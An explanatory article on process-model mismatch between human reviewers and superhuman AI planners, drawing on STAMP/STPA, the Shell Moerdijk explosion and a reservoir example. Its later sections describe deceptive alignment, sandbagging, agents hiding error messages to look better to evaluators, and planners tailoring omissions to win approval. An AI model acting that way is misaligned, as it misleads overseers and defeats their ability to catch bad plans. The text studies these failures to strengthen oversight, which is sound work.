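# Process model mismatch between human reviewers and superhuman AI planners

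## Process models and how wrong ones cause accidents

In control theory and system safety engineering, a process model is a controller's representation of the current state of the process it controls, how the process's variables relate, and how the process can change. A controller is any person or machine that issues commands to keep a process within set limits. Thermostats, airline pilots, and oil refinery managers all have process models. When the model is wrong, the controller can issue a command that would suit the situation in the model but is dangerous in the actual one.

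People who review plans made by AI systems are controllers in this sense. A reviewer approves, rejects, amends or halts an AI planner's proposed course of action, based on beliefs about the world and the planner. Some planners are superhuman, meaning that their plans are better than those of the best people in the domain. The reviewer's process model may then fail to match the planner's world model, which is the planner's representation of how its environment responds to actions. It may also fail to match the facts, and this second mismatch is the one that causes harm. The practical question is which feedback could correct the reviewer's process model in time.

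In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) set out STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory that links wrong process models to accidents. Traditional safety engineering traces an accident to a chain of failures, in which one part breaks and causes the next to fail. STAMP treats safety as a property of the whole system. The system is safe while it stays within its safety constraints, the limits on its behaviour that must hold to avoid losses. An accident happens when the system's controllers do not enforce these constraints, which can occur even when every part is working.

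The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how a wrong process model can cause an accident. According to Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook of hazard analysis, the lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals. This noise was expected, but the software requirements didn't mention it, and the programmers had the software start early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

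### The control loop

Leveson's simplest example of a controller is a thermostat. Its process model holds the current temperature, the setpoint and perhaps a few rules about how temperature changes. When the temperature in the model is below the setpoint, the thermostat switches on a heating element. A sensor returns the new temperature, and the thermostat updates its model and switches the heat off when the temperature reaches the setpoint.

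Four conditions must hold for this or any other control to work:

- Goal: the controller has something to maintain, such as the setpoint. In STAMP the goals are the safety constraints.
- Action: the controller can affect the state of the process, through actuators such as the heating element.
- Observability: the controller can find out the state of the process, through sensors.
- Model: the controller is, or contains, a model of the process.

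A thermostat with a broken sensor still has its goal, its heater and its rules, and it will go on heating a hot room.

Whether in software or in a person's head, a process model contains the required relationships among the variables, their current values, and the ways the process can change state. Process models vary enormously in size, and air traffic control needs one with a great many variables. Controllers higher up an organisation need a different level of detail. A refinery manager must know the condition of the safety equipment and the training of the workforce. The chief executive of the oil company has a much less detailed picture of each refinery but needs a broader one of safety across the company.

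### How a process model goes wrong

Leveson gives four ways in which a process model comes to differ from the process, and her accident cases supply examples.

- The model is wrong from the start. A typing error on a data tape gave false figures to the software that steered a Titan/Centaur rocket, and the mission lost both the rocket and its Milstar satellite. Each group of testers thought that another group had tried the software with the real tape.
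- Feedback is missing or incorrect. Before a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia, its crew was searching for a waypoint that lay behind the aircraft, and the cockpit displays left out waypoints behind the aircraft.
- The controller updates the model incorrectly. On the Ariane 501 launch, the steering software processed an error message as if it were data, and it then sent the engine nozzles commands that did not fit the rocket's true attitude.
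- The controller takes no account of time lags. In a missile-defence example, a launch station can change from simulators to live interceptors, and notice of the change reaches the fire-control computer a moment later. A command meant for a test could reach live missiles in the interval.

The most common fault in a process model is incompleteness, where the model doesn't account for some state or disturbance that then occurs. No model is complete, so Leveson counts one as complete enough when a controller can use it without violating a safety constraint. This standard is encouraging for someone reviewing a superhuman planner, because meeting it requires far less than knowing everything the planner knows.

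Leveson states as a basic principle of system theory that no control system will perform better than its measuring channel, the route by which information about the state of the process reaches the controller. The controller must always infer that state from measurements, which may be late or inexact. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system, for instance, computes the range of another aircraft from the time a message takes to go out and return.

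She states the principle without proving it, and it needs a small qualification. A controller with a good model can act well for a while without fresh measurements, and engineers rely on this to cope with delays. But this works only while the process behaves as the model predicts, and the controller needs a measurement to detect when it no longer does. Reading a plan more carefully therefore cannot give a reviewer information that no channel carries.

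### Unsafe control actions and STPA

A wrong model does harm through what the controller then does or omits. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in one of four ways:

- the controller gives it when it is dangerous;
- the controller withholds it when safety requires it;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or out of order;
- the controller stops it too soon or applies it too long.

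Which of these matter depends on the hazard. In the missile-defence example, the hazard is an inadvertent launch, and one of the commands under study is "fire enable", which lets a launch station accept orders for its interceptors. Sending it wrongly or too early could lead to an inadvertent launch, while sending it late only delays a launch. The command can't be stopped too soon because it is a single signal with no duration. Approval of a plan can be analysed in the same way.

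System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, applies these categories before anything has gone wrong. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, published in 2026, gives it four steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Model the control structure, with commands running down it and feedback running up.
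3. Identify the control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Identify the scenarios that could bring each of them about, wrong process models included.

The 2011 book uses the example of a high-energy power source behind a door. The hazard is that the door is open while the power is on, and the unsafe control action is that the controller fails to cut the power when the door opens. The analyst then examines each part of the control loop for possible causes. The controller's model may show the door as closed when it is open, the controller may send a command that never reaches the switch, or the door sensor may respond late.

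The person about to reach inside also has a process model, but a weak one. They assume the power is off only because the door is open. Leveson suggests adding a light that shows whether the power is on. The light should be lit when the power is off, so that a burned-out bulb doesn't suggest that the power is off.

### The supervisor's second model

Leveson holds that anyone who supervises an automated controller must maintain two process models, one of the process and one of the automation. The second is necessary because what happens next depends partly on the automation's state and the rules it follows. Pilots who lose track of their autopilot's mode can understand flight well and still be wrong about what the aircraft will do.

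She wants the supervisor to have direct input from the sensors for the same reason. If the supervisor learns about the process only through the automation, and the automation has registered a false state, it acts on that state and also displays it to the supervisor, whose job is to catch the error. The supervisor then has a wrong picture of the process and wrongly believes that the automation is working. A separate line to the sensors gives the supervisor independent feedback, meaning feedback whose content the supervised system does not produce or select.

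Leveson also says that people must be able to learn and understand the automation's control algorithm, and that its behaviour must be consistent. Consistency is a stronger demand than determinism, since a deterministic program can still respond differently to the same input as a result of something the operator did not do and may not know about. Operators also need room to experiment and some continuing manual work, because only watching erodes their skill and confidence. In her view, supervising a computer almost always takes more skill and knowledge than doing the work by hand, so operators don't need less training.

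These conditions suit automation with an algorithm that engineers can know and evaluate, which is how Leveson's book describes software. A learned planner that outperforms its reviewers fits that description badly, and the condition "learn and understand the algorithm" becomes difficult to meet. In the 2026 paper, Leveson predicts that AI in process control will aggravate the problems operators already have in supervising automation, but she cites no data for this.

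### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

On the evening of 3 June 2014, two explosions and a fire wrecked part of a Shell petrochemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. The Dutch Safety Board's *Explosions MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* records two injured employees and debris 800 metres away. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson used the Board's findings to reconstruct the event with CAST, an accident analysis method based on STAMP.

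Operators were restarting a unit with two reactors after replacing its catalyst, which came as pellets containing copper, chromium and barium. As part of the restart, they had to circulate liquid ethylbenzene through the pellets and heat it. The pellets had to stay wet so that the liquid could carry heat away, but the nitrogen flow was too low to distribute the liquid properly. In the last hour, the flow of ethylbenzene to the second reactor fell almost to zero twice.

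Dry zones formed among the pellets, where the ethylbenzene reacted with barium chromate and the heat could not escape. As these hotspots grew hotter, a reaction with copper oxide began and released gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel had risen past its limit, and an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but also trapped the gas. The pressure climbed faster than the relief devices could handle, the reactor burst, and the first separation vessel followed 20 seconds later. Leveson finds that none of the physical controls failed before the vessels themselves gave way.

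Operators, designers and hazard analysts had all believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. KIVI, the Dutch engineering society, traces this belief to a 1977 test at 130°C with the catalyst then in use. The catalyst later changed, and according to IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, the new one contained more active metals in oxidised form. Nobody repeated the test. The process model had probably been adequate at first, but the process changed and no measurement showed that the model no longer matched it.

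Shell had a programme of experiments on runaway reactions, but it did not cover this one because the liquid was considered inert. Marion den Hollander, a safety engineer at the company, gave this explanation at a meeting reported by KIVI. Because of the false belief, Shell did not run the test that would have exposed it. The people involved shared the same wrong process model, so an operator who asked a designer for a second opinion would have heard the same thing. One lesson den Hollander drew was that development teams must let outsiders help review the experimental programme.

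The operators also had poor feedback during the restart. In Leveson's account, the reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots, and the operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought alarms and pressure swings were normal during a restart. They also thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat. Their work instructions omitted the nitrogen flow, which neither they nor the designers thought was critical. The automated control system was configured for normal operation and gave them almost no help during the restart.

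### What the diagnosis adds

Wrong process models may explain too much. After any accident in which somebody acted badly, an investigator who knows the outcome can find a belief that would have made the action sensible and declare that belief wrong. To counter hindsight bias, Leveson tells investigators to ask why the action made sense to the person at the time, and she argues that saying an operator "failed" is pejorative and explains nothing. Her rule guards against blame, but an investigator who follows it still knows the outcome and can still choose a belief to fit it.

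In her Moerdijk analysis, she filled in Shell's control structure from the official report, the company's website and her general knowledge of the industry, and she acknowledges that it almost surely did not match the real one. She wrote the analysis for a European exercise that tried several methods on the same accident. JRC (2018), a summary from the European Commission's research centre, cautions that one of the other methods may leave many questions about timing and causes unanswered when the analysis is based on a finished report.

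Identifying the operators' wrong process model is useful if it leads to different repairs, as it does at Moerdijk. Investigators who conclude only that the operators did not respond to alarms may recommend discipline or retraining. If they find that the operators took the alarms for a normal part of restarting, they can look for a signal that would have corrected that belief, such as a display of the rate of temperature rise or readings from more sensors in the reactor. For the designers and analysts, Leveson proposes a routine check for changes in the catalyst. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that prosecutors wanted the maximum fine because Shell had not done all it could to prevent the blast. They may well have been right, but a fine does not identify the missing measurement.

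Evidence can also disprove a claim about someone's process model. If an analyst had known of the reaction and pressed on to save time, the fault would lie in that person's goals rather than their process model. The Moerdijk case is partly unsettled. The change of catalyst had already led to similar incidents, without explosions, at other Shell installations. Leveson asks whether reports of them reached the company's safety records, whether the Moerdijk designers ever checked, and whether the designers knew of the incidents but thought them irrelevant to their plant. Shell needed a better feedback channel if the reports never arrived, but a better channel would have changed nothing if the designers received the reports and dismissed them.

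### A test before the fact

Hindsight matters less when analysts must find a flaw without knowing about the accident it caused. Leveson's 2026 paper describes such a test, which Jamal and colleagues published in 2022. They compared STPA with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a common method in the process industry. In a HAZOP, a team works through possible deviations, such as "no flow" in a pipe.

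The subject was a carbon dioxide removal system at a real fertiliser plant, with both automated and human controls. An experienced HAZOP team had studied it before the plant started operating, and independent reviewers had checked the results for gaps. The study generated 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing factor was that the HAZOP had missed a requirement to close a seal gas supply valve whenever a unit called the methanator tripped.

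A team of qualified STPA analysts then analyzed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant opened. The team had less than half as many people and less than half as much time as the HAZOP team, and was less familiar with the design, though it could ask questions that the analysis raised. Both teams found physical faults such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes and corrective actions identified after the fire. The HAZOP had also dealt inadequately with several problems that a theory of process models would emphasize, including missing feedback, operators' mistaken assumptions about the automation, and automatic functions that behave the same way in all but one case.

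This is better evidence than any reconstruction, but it covers only one system and one incident. HAZOP had already missed something at this plant, so the comparison was more likely to show an advantage for STPA than for HAZOP. Leveson gives no count of STPA's recommendations to compare with the 436, so it is unclear how many of STPA's were of little use. She is also reporting on a method she developed.

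Leveson's claims have grown more careful. In 2018, she and Thomas wrote that STPA had been evaluated many times against older methods, including HAZOP, and had always found every causal scenario the others found and many more. In 2026, Leveson counts very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, criticises the published ones for inexperienced STPA teams and overly simple applications, and calls for more. The fertiliser study measured what analysts could find in a design, not whether plants that correct their controllers' models go on to have fewer accidents.

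## Approving a plan as a control action

In a hypothetical case, a water company uses an AI planner to run a reservoir above a town. The planner proposes draining the reservoir because it forecasts a storm, and an engineer must approve or reject the plan.

The control structure consists of a planner that proposes, a reviewer who decides (here, the engineer), an executor that acts, and the world it acts on. The executor may be a crew at the gates, a separate program or the planner itself. Once the gates open, the water level falls, and the storm either arrives or doesn't. Readings of these events go back to the planner. They may reach the reviewer by a separate route or only through the planner.

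Approving a plan is a control action in this structure, as are rejecting, amending and halting one. The planner controls the reservoir, so the reviewer is supervising automation. But the reviewer has less freedom than most supervisors, because the planner chooses which plans to submit. The reviewer may approve the best plan submitted without learning that there was a better one.

Many users of ordinary software are now in this position. AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, ask their users for approval as they work, so the user is also the overseer. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the idea of a "human in the loop" combines several traditions. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses can serve as training data. One click on "approve"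 can do all three, so it may release a plan and also teach the planner what kind of plan people accept.

A single approval can also cover many actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents' chains of actions are becoming too long for people to approve every step. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, with looser requirements for agents that have proven reliable. The reviewer's process model then has to stay accurate for everything the planner does before the next decision point.

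### The reviewer's models and the planner's

The engineer's model of the world covers the water level, the chance of a storm and what lies downstream. Their model of the planner covers the data it uses, how often its forecasts come true and its objective. Leveson requires both models of anyone who supervises automation.

In addition to its world model, the planner may have a model of what the reviewing engineer knows, checks and usually approves. An autopilot has no such model and does not adjust its displays to what the pilot will accept. Even without an explicit model of the reviewer, a planner trained on past approvals may learn which descriptions and omissions tend to get plans approved.

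This distinction affects the choice of feedback channel. The engineer can use a rain gauge to correct an estimate of rainfall, but the gauge alone cannot show what the planner is trying to achieve.

### What a reviewer has to believe

In STPA, analysts look for wrong process models but get limited help in understanding why people behave as they do. In her 2017 MIT thesis, *Engineering for humans*, France proposed an extension for human controllers. It divides the controller's process model into beliefs about process states, process behaviours and the environment. The analyst then asks how the person updates those beliefs and chooses an action, in order to explain why an unsafe action could look appropriate in context. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) applied the method to pilots' control of pitch during stall recovery, using scenarios from the Air France 447 accident.

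*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller example from work by General Motors and MIT. The unsafe control action is that a driver does not brake when the parking computer fails to react to an obstacle. The driver may think the system is on when it has switched itself off, a wrong belief about state. They may think the system will brake automatically, a wrong belief about behaviour. Or they may see the obstacle but not realise it is in the car's path, a wrong belief about the environment.

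The analysts then ask why the driver failed to update each belief correctly. If the system switched itself off, the driver may have missed the change, or noticed it without understanding it. A driver with correct beliefs may still not brake, because they are waiting for the computer to act or don't know that the brake works during automatic parking.

The same headings apply to the engineer at the reservoir:

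- Process states: how full the reservoir is, which version of the planner is running, and whether it has received this morning's readings.
- Process behaviours: how fast the water will leave, how the planner acts when its forecast is uncertain, and whether it will stop if the engineer withdraws approval.
- Environment: whether a storm is coming, and who is on the riverbank.
- Updates: whether the engineer noticed last night's change to the planner's software and understood what it altered.
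- Choice of action: whether the engineer knows that they have the authority to refuse, or assumes that someone else will catch a bad plan.

Green and colleagues also distinguish a driver who believes there is no pedestrian from one who is aware of not knowing whether there is one. The second driver may look. This distinction is especially useful for reviewing superhuman plans, since the reviewer will often be unable to follow the reasoning. An engineer who realises they haven't understood the plan can ask for a test, while one who wrongly thinks they have understood it has no reason to.

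The parking study also gives a reason to doubt that better automation leaves the human with less to get wrong. The analysts compared four designs, from one that only steered to one that also braked, changed gear, accelerated and responded to obstacles. In order of increasing automation, they found 42, 41, 38 and 44 possible unsafe control actions by the driver. Those by the computer rose from 5 to 28. These counts do not show how often drivers would make each mistake.

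### Four unsafe approvals

An approval can be unsafe in each of the four ways that STPA recognises:

- Given when it is dangerous: the engineer approves draining while people are camping on the riverbank below the dam.
- Withheld when safety requires it: the engineer rejects the plan, and the storm overfills the reservoir and floods the town.
- Given too late: the engineer approves after the rain has begun, and the released water adds to a river already in flood.
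- Applied too long: the engineer gives standing permission to keep the water low, and nobody withdraws it before a drought.

Unlike a single approval, a standing permission has a duration. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) expect that errors of timing and duration could be particularly hard to overcome when an AI system works much faster than its human controller. If the planner can open every gate within a second, the engineer who has the power to halt it may not be able to do so in time.

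### Disagreeing with a better planner

When a supervisor and a conventional machine disagree, engineers can check the machine against its specification. A reviewer has no comparable specification for a superhuman planner's judgement. The planner's world model may be more accurate than the reviewer's process model, so the reviewer cannot tell from a mismatch alone which one is wrong.

Suppose the engineer sees a clear sky and wrongly rules out a storm, while the planner has found signs of one in data the engineer can't interpret. Rejecting the plan would be unsafe, and the engineer needs better evidence about the weather.

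Now suppose the engineer is right and the planner is wrong. The engineer knows that a gate has jammed, but the maintenance log the planner uses has no entry for it. Rejecting the plan is now correct, even though the planner still has a better track record than the engineer. An engineer who always defers to the planner may make fewer mistakes overall, but will approve the plans that a reviewer is there to stop.

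The reviewer and the planner may both be wrong in the same way. If both rely on a survey that overstates how much water the river channel can carry, they will agree, and comparing their views won't reveal the error. Only a measurement that doesn't depend on the survey could correct it. Operators, designers and analysts at Shell Moerdijk similarly shared a false belief.

Finally, the planner may be right about the world but pursue a different goal than the engineer assumes. It might forecast the storm correctly but aim to sell as much electricity as possible, so it sends water through the turbines at a rate that floods farmland. If every forecast in the plan is true, an engineer who checks them one by one will become more confident in the planner without discovering that their own model of its goal is wrong.

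### What the decision turns on

Suppose draining the reservoir loses 10 units of value in water and power. A storm would do 100 units of damage if the reservoir were full and none if it were empty. The engineer puts the chance of a storm at 5%, so leaving the reservoir full has an expected loss of 5, and the engineer should reject the plan to drain it. An honest planner puts the chance at 60%, which raises the expected loss to 60 and makes draining the better choice.

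Let q be the probability that the planner is honest and its 60% is correct. Otherwise, the engineer's 5% is correct. The expected cost of rejecting the plan is then:

100 × [0.60q + 0.05(1 − q)] = 5 + 55q

Approving costs 10 and rejecting costs 5 + 55q on average, so the engineer should approve if q is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. Even an engineer who thinks there is an 80% chance that the planner's forecast is wrong should approve, because rejecting would cost 16 on average.

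But this calculation assumes that a dishonest planner's plan costs no more than an honest one's. Suppose it costs 100, perhaps because it releases the water onto homes that the plan doesn't mention. The expected cost of approving is then 10q + 100(1 − q), or 100 − 90q. The engineer should approve only if q exceeds 95/145, or about 0.66. If the dishonest plan cost 1,000, the threshold would be about 0.95.

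The weather forecasts are the same in both versions, but with q at 0.5, the engineer should approve in the first and reject in the second. The decision therefore depends on the model of the planner. Improving the engineer's own forecast has only a small effect. If they raised their estimate of a storm from 5% to 20% and kept q at 0.5, the threshold would fall from 0.66 to about 0.62.

Independent feedback can have more effect when it also changes q. Suppose that q starts at 0.5 and the engineer consults a separate weather service, which gives a warning before 80% of storms and a false alarm on 20% of the occasions when no storm comes. The probability of a warning is 56% if the planner's forecast is correct and 23% if the engineer's is, so a warning raises q to about 0.71. It also makes a storm more likely under either forecast. Rejecting the plan now has an expected loss of about 66, compared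 with about 36 for approving it, so the engineer should approve.

The calculation generously assumes that a dishonest planner also gives a false forecast, which the weather service can expose. A planner with a different goal and an accurate world model could propose its harmful plan when a real storm was coming. The weather service's warning would then confirm the forecast but give the reviewer no evidence of the harm. To use independent feedback well, the reviewer has to know which belief it tests.

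### Six wrong models of an AI system

Barrett and colleagues list six scenarios in which a human controller has a wrong process model of a system that contains AI. They consider only a simple structure, with a human controller and a system already in operation.

Three of the scenarios concern goals. In outer misalignment, the controller believes developers trained the system for one objective, but the reward they used encodes a slightly different one, and the tests don't distinguish the two. In inner misalignment, the system acquires another objective during training, and evaluation before deployment doesn't reveal it. In deceptive alignment, the system can recognise an evaluation and behaves as intended during it, so the controller mistakes the test results for proof of alignment. The system then pursues its own objective when it is unlikely to be caught.

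The controller may also misjudge the system's capability. It may underestimate the system because new abilities have emerged or because the system has deliberately underperformed in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The safeguards then suit a weaker system. The controller may instead overestimate the system and rely on it for a task it can't do.

In the sixth scenario, conditions no longer match those in the training data. The system performs badly, monitoring does not detect the change, and the controller still assumes the old conditions apply. At the reservoir, this could happen after someone clears the forest upstream and rain runs off faster. The engineer's model of the planner might have been accurate a year earlier.

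*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) restates the problem of underestimated capability as a safety constraint. If an AI model's capabilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards can cover, the wider system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The constraint is sensible, but it depends on measuring capability reliably, and sandbagging would corrupt that measurement.

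All six scenarios involve a mistaken model of the AI, which fits the reservoir calculation. But Barrett and colleagues also describe an AI that understands the intended objectives better than its controller and refuses a dangerous command. A controller who doesn't see the danger may think the AI is pursuing its own goals. They also don't attribute every bad decision to a mistaken process model, since a controller may know that a system needs to be shut down but leave it running because the organisation depends on it.

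The list comes from reasoning about control structures, and the researchers do not claim that it is complete. They tried their framework on one hypothetical system, an intelligence agency's AI for monitoring chats, and found it straightforward to apply. The trial shows that analysts can use the framework, but not that it prevents losses. The researchers also say it is an open question whether the framework can be used for artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and there can be no evidence on this yet.

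Barrett and colleagues offer an analogy with organisations, to which analysts have applied STPA. A chief executive controls thousands of people who are collectively more capable than the executive. They acknowledge that AI may differ in speed, in how hard it optimises and in how far it can scale deception. They suggest that if no control structure can contain a superintelligence, the analysis could still show designers that they should not build it.

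### When the reviewer sees only part of what happened

Approvals can affect future plans as well as the present one if developers use them for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs, a program estimates from their choices what they value, and developers train the system to produce more of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what this process rewards when the people see only part of what the system did.

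In their model, a human evaluator sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the option with the higher expected value under that belief. The learning algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If events fully determine the observations, then even with unlimited comparisons the algorithm favours a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises apparent value, the average value the evaluator believes the policy delivers. This may differ from the policy's true value.

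The evaluator overestimates some courses of events and underestimates others. Let A be a policy's apparent value, V its true value, O the average overestimate and U the average underestimate. Then:

A − V = O − U

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: O is higher and A is higher. The policy looks better while making the evaluator overestimate it more.
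- Overjustification: U is lower and V is lower. The policy corrects the evaluator's underestimates, but at the expense of true value.

Their main theorem compares a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value with one that is best by true value but not by apparent value. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Moving from the second policy to the first raises A and lowers V, so A − V increases. Since O − U equals A − V, O must have risen, U must have fallen, or both. A rise in O is deceptive inflation because A has also risen, and a fall in U is overjustification because V has also fallen.

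Under the theorem, a policy can be better than it looks without being the best available. The best policy can also be worse than it looks, so a reviewer who finds that a planner has exaggerated hasn't yet shown that another planner would do better.

Two small examples illustrate the failures. In one, an agent has to install graphics drivers and CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on its chips, while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, and training favours doing so if the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a log that doesn't mention CUDA. In the other, the agent installs Python and a mathematical library, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the evaluator is too suspicious of silence, training favours a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

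Lang and colleagues calculated how suspicious the evaluator must be for the agent's behaviour to change, and compared these predictions with simulations. The predictions matched every case in the error-hiding example and all but four in the other example. Because the evaluators were synthetic, the comparison confirms the mathematics but does not show how often real reviewers cause either failure.

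The problem has one exception, which the researchers consider unrealistic. An evaluator who knew the exact policy and how the environment works, and who reasoned perfectly, would judge the policy correctly without observing anything it did. For any evaluator who falls short of this, what they can observe still matters.

Developers might instead work out what the evaluator believes and correct for it, but some ambiguity can remain even when they know those beliefs exactly. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. A program could infer that people greatly value success with hidden errors and still fit all the feedback.

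Ordinary RLHF failed to produce the best policy in four simulated cases. Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs produced it in three of them, but in the fourth the agent continued to hide errors. The researchers attribute one of the successes to luck, because their theory predicted ambiguity in that case too.

The theorem applies to any policy that maximises apparent value, so it is also relevant to a planner that proposes whatever it expects the reviewer to like best. But Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator's observations depend only on what happened, not directly on what the system reports. They mention but do not analyse the case of an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the value is rising. A reviewer who has only a written plan depends heavily on the planner's report, so plan review may well be harder than the setting they analysed.

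### Modelling the reviewer's beliefs

In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators who watched a video sometimes thought it had succeeded when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes assigning the evaluator's feedback to the behaviour they believed they saw. In this case, the approval would count in favour of grasping the ball.

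Their theory also covers evaluators who see everything but don't understand it, such as someone who can read every line of a proof but can't tell whether it is correct. This is closer to the position of a person reviewing a superhuman plan. The evaluator rates each piece of behaviour by the features they believe it has, such as whether code is valid or contains a security flaw, while its real worth depends on the features it actually has.

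Lang and Forré give an example with code, illustrated here with invented ratings. An evaluator overlooks a flaw in one block of code, believes the block is valid and has no flaws, and rates it 1. They notice a flaw in another valid block and rate it −4. Someone who knows what the evaluator believed about each block can infer that validity is worth 1 and a flaw −5, so the first block is really worth −4.

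Without the block where the evaluator recognised the flaw, this inference would be impossible, because the ratings would fit a person who likes security flaws as well as one who dislikes them. Lang and Forré derive the general condition that the features the evaluator believes they see must, taken together, be varied enough to reconstruct the true ones. In particular, the evaluator must sometimes recognise each kind of flaw that can occur, but need not recognise every instance.

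This is a much weaker requirement than perfect understanding, and it helps identify which examples to show a reviewer. But a superhuman planner might produce kinds of flaws that no reviewer ever recognises, which would break the condition. The method also needs a model of what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a substitute model that can represent the same values and feedback. They suggest building one from large AI models, perhaps by prompting a model to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version. They call this step the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it.

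Even if the method works, it corrects only what the AI learns from the reviewer's feedback. The reviewer's own process model doesn't change, so the reviewer still thinks the flawed code is safe and would still approve it. An accurate model of the reviewer could also help a planner get a bad plan approved, since it would show which flaws the reviewer tends to miss.

### Channels that could correct the reviewer

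Information can correct the reviewer directly only if it reaches them before the decision, or at least while they can still halt the plan. Lang and colleagues suggest letting people question the system about what they can't see, or combining partial observations, which are easier to obtain, with some full ones. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, treats model evaluation results as an input to process models. For a system already in operation, Leveson lists audits, incident investigations and reporting systems as feedback channels.

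Outcomes are valuable evidence because the planner doesn't write them, but a single outcome may be weak evidence. In the reservoir example, with q at 0.5, a storm would raise q to about 0.92, since the engineer thought a storm so unlikely. A dry week would lower q only to about 0.30, because even a correct 60% forecast of a storm leaves a 40% chance of no storm.

The channels differ in which of the reviewer's models they can correct and in how much control the planner has over their content.

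| Channel | What it could correct | Is it independent of the planner? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's account of its plan | The reviewer's models of the world and of the planner | No. The planner produces and selects the content. | It may omit whatever would lead the reviewer to reject the plan. |
| The planner's internals, meaning the computations inside it | Mainly the model of the planner, including what its world model contains | Partly. The planner produces the computations, but the reviewer can choose which to examine. | Someone has to translate them into terms that the reviewer understands. |
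| A second AI that checks the plan | Both models | Only if it has its own information and does not rely on the planner's account. | It may share the planner's errors, and the reviewer needs a model of it too. |
| Tests before execution | The model of the planner, and the model of the world where the test uses real conditions | Yes, if the reviewer chooses the tests and measures the results separately. | The planner may behave differently in tests, and a simulation may contain the same false assumption as the plan. |
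| Outcomes during execution | Mainly the model of the world | Yes, if the readings reach the reviewer without passing through the planner. | They help with the current plan only if the reviewer can still halt it safely. |
| Outcomes after execution | Both models, for later decisions | Yes, if someone other than the planner collects and selects them. | They come too late for the current plan and do not show what a rejected plan would have done. |

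## The view that reviewer and planner can be brought to agree

A reviewer who rejects a good plan may be missing only one or two facts that the planner has. If so, the reviewer needs only the parts of the planner's world model that affect this plan. This is the strongest reason to think that people can keep reviewing planners that outperform them. It also fits Leveson's view that a process model can be adequate without being complete.

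Engineers can reduce the mismatch by having the planner explain its plan until the plan makes sense to the reviewer, which keeps the full benefit of the better plan. Alternatively, they can have the planner propose only plans that already make sense to the reviewer, which requires less effort from the reviewer but may produce worse plans.

### Correcting the reviewer's model

Most early work on explaining plans had the planner justify its decisions in terms of its own model. This helps an expert who is debugging the planner, but not someone who understands the task differently. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed model reconciliation, in which the planner compares its model with the person's and tells the person what to change in theirs.

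A model in this sense has three parts:

- the state of the world at the start;
- the goal;
- the available actions, each with a cost, preconditions that must hold before it, and effects.

The reviewer's model approximates the planner's, so the reviewer can be wrong about the world, the planner's abilities, or its goal. A plan is optimal in a model if it reaches the goal at the lowest cost under that model. The reviewer needs an explanation when a plan is optimal in the planner's model but not in their own.

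A complete explanation is a set of corrections, all consistent with the planner's model, that makes the plan optimal in the human's model too. Let H be the human's model and E the corrections. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in M. Then a complete explanation satisfies:

C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

The planner searches for the smallest E that does this.

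Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the idea with Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple. To have it carry a block to another location, a person who doesn't know about the arm expects three actions: pick up the block, move, and put it down. The planner's plan has four, with "tuck" before "move". If plans are judged by their number of actions, this one looks too long in the person's model, where three actions seem to work. A reviewer might delete the extra step, and the robot could then topple.

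The person's model is missing the precondition that the robot can move only when its arm is tucked. Once they add it, the three-action plan no longer works in their model and the planner's plan is optimal.

The person still doesn't know that moving also requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso. This does no harm until they learn the first fact without the second. They will then expect a separate "crouch" action, and the plan will look wrong again. The planner can prevent this with a slightly longer explanation that no later correction will undo. For Fetch, that explanation consists of both facts.

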